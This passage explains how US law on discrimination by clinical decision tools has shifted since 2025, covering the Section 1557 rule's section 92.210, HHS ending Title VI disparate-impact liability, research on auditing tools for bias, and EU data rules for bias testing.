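### The 2025 court ruling

On 22 October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, struck down parts of the 2024 regulation to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. A June 2026 Federal Register notice lists the affected provisions and confirms that the others remain in force. Section 92.210 is not on the list.

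Because of the ruling, if a calculator gives a transgender patient a poor estimate because neither sex entry fits, HHS will not treat that as gender-identity discrimination under the regulation. The duty to identify tools that use sex as an input is unchanged.

The status of the department's advice is less certain than that of the regulation, because a letter is easier to withdraw. HHS's *Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents under Executive Order 14192* (2026) withdrew several older documents in January 2026, but not the letter on AI. Officials can also change how they enforce the same text.

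### Harm from tools without a race input

Paragraphs (b) and (c) apply only to tools with inputs that measure a protected characteristic. *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act* (La Cava, Cohen and Aysola, 2025) argues that this misdirects hospitals' attention. Its main evidence is a set of known cases. The cost-based tool of 2019 had no race input, and neither did chest X-ray models that missed more disease in underserved groups, so a hospital that audited only tools with a race input would not have checked any of them.

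The researchers also simulated two equally large groups with the same distribution of a risk factor, but 20% of one group and 50% of the other had the outcome. When they equalised positive predictive value, the error rates differed between the groups, and when they equalised the error rates, positive predictive value differed.

Chouldechova described this conflict between fairness measures. If the outcome is more common in one group, almost any tool will look discriminatory by some measure, and HHS has not said which measure counts legally. La Cava and colleagues object that a duty not to discriminate assumes that a non-discriminatory design exists, which may not be true. The simulation doesn't test whether audits miss harm, since both of its groups are identified to the model.

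La Cava and colleagues propose that hospitals start with tools that predict outcomes already known to differ between groups, whatever inputs the tools use. This is a better rule for finding harm, and it would have identified the cost-based tool, because chronic illness differs by race. But it would also cover a great many tools. The researchers point out that HHS assumed a hospital could review all its tools in one hour, whereas the national task force spent ten months on the kidney formula.

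The regulation also prohibits discrimination on combinations of characteristics, but few hospitals have enough patients to check for it. La Cava and colleagues divided 198,823 emergency admissions at a Boston hospital into 270 groups by race, sex, age and language. Only about 65% of the groups were large enough to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 50%, and about 20% were large enough to distinguish 40% from 50%.

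The duty could also push hospitals towards worse tools. If a race input requires paperwork and a proxy doesn't, a hospital may prefer the tool with the proxy even when it is less accurate for minority patients. HHS partly anticipated this, writing that discrimination by proxy is also illegal, but that hospitals need not search for every tool with an indirect measure of race and should only take care with those known to use one. In its letter, HHS also treated pulse oximeters as a risk that may call for mitigation, although they have no race input. The department has therefore sometimes expected more than paragraphs (b) and (c) literally require.

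### The end of disparate-impact liability under Title VI

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, or intentionally treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race, from disparate impact, or using a neutral rule that harms one group more. La Cava and colleagues expected most lawsuits over decision tools to claim disparate impact, since such claims don't require proof of intent. Plaintiffs can no longer bring some of these claims.

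Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits race discrimination in federally funded programmes. On 23 July 2026 HHS announced that it was ending disparate-impact liability in its Title VI regulations, effective immediately. The Department of Justice (2025) had done the same with its own regulations the previous December, following a presidential order. HHS deleted the ban on methods that have the effect of discriminating, and a provision that let funded organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were serving poorly, according to *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), a summary by LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of services for older people.

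Even before this change, individuals could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI, because the Supreme Court had ruled against such suits in 2001. The change removes the government's power to act on effects alone. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when deciding whether discrimination was intentional.

Suppose a hospital still used a tool like the one from 2019, which ranks patients by cost and passes over sicker Black patients. Under Title VI, HHS would now have to show that the hospital intended to pass over those patients. Evidence that managers knew about the bias and kept the tool would help HHS's case, but American courts have generally held that knowing about an unequal effect is not the same as intending it.

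Section 1557 might still apply to that hospital. The July rule changed only the Title VI regulations, and section 92.210 remains in force. But Section 1557 takes its prohibited grounds and its means of enforcement from four older laws, including Title VI for race and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act for disability. If a court limits race claims under Section 1557 to what Title VI allows, unequal effects alone will not be enough to prove a violation.

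The Supreme Court has not decided whether Section 1557 allows claims of disproportionate harm. Patients with HIV made such a claim in *CVS v. Doe* about a requirement to use mail-order pharmacies, but the case ended in a dismissal that left the question open, as CHLPI (2025), Harvard Law School's health law centre, explains. HHS cannot settle the question with a new interpretation either. The O'Neill Institute's *Legal Challenges Against ACA's Section 1557 Anti-Discrimination Protections* notes that since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, judges have to find the best reading of a statute themselves, without deferring to the agency. That weakens the department's new position as much as its old one. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI*, which accuses the Justice Department of misrepresenting the law, expects the full effects to take years to appear.

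| Tool | Duty to identify and mitigate under 92.210 | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney formula with the race coefficient | Yes | Little, since a race-free formula is available |
| American version of FRAX | Yes | Whether greater accuracy justifies a race term |
| Separate troponin thresholds for women and men | Yes | How much justification a sex term needs |
| Cost-based tool without a race input | No, but the general ban in (a) applies | Whether unequal effects alone break the law |

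The July rule may also affect how hospitals repair a tool. A hospital that sets separate thresholds for Black and white patients treats them differently by race, so a white patient who did not qualify for care could allege intentional discrimination. Changing the label or measuring the missing factor directly carries less of this risk because neither requires the patient's race when the tool is used. Auditing a tool by race does not change anyone's treatment, and the July rule does not prohibit it.

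Hospitals may also have to do more of the checking themselves. When HHS wrote section 92.210, it relied on a separate rule that required developers of certified health record software to disclose how their prediction tools work. *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (Yesil, 2026), a short commentary, reports that HHS has since moved to loosen its requirements for developers, which leaves health systems to vet the tools on their own. A hospital can protect itself with a contract that requires the developer to disclose how a tool works, including its inputs and its results by race and sex.

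### Testing for bias in Europe

In the European Union, getting the data for an audit is often the first difficulty. The General Data Protection Regulation treats data on racial or ethnic origin, like health data, as a special category. Organisations may use such data only under an exception, such as the patient's explicit consent or research with legal safeguards. Sex is not a special category, so comparing women with men is simpler.

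The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds a narrow exception for developers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. They may use special categories of data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other organisations and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

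The exception suits a single test before launch better than ongoing checks, because a developer that has deleted the data can't use it to repeat the audit a year later. It is also written for developers, so a hospital that wants to test a model it has bought needs another legal basis, such as consent.
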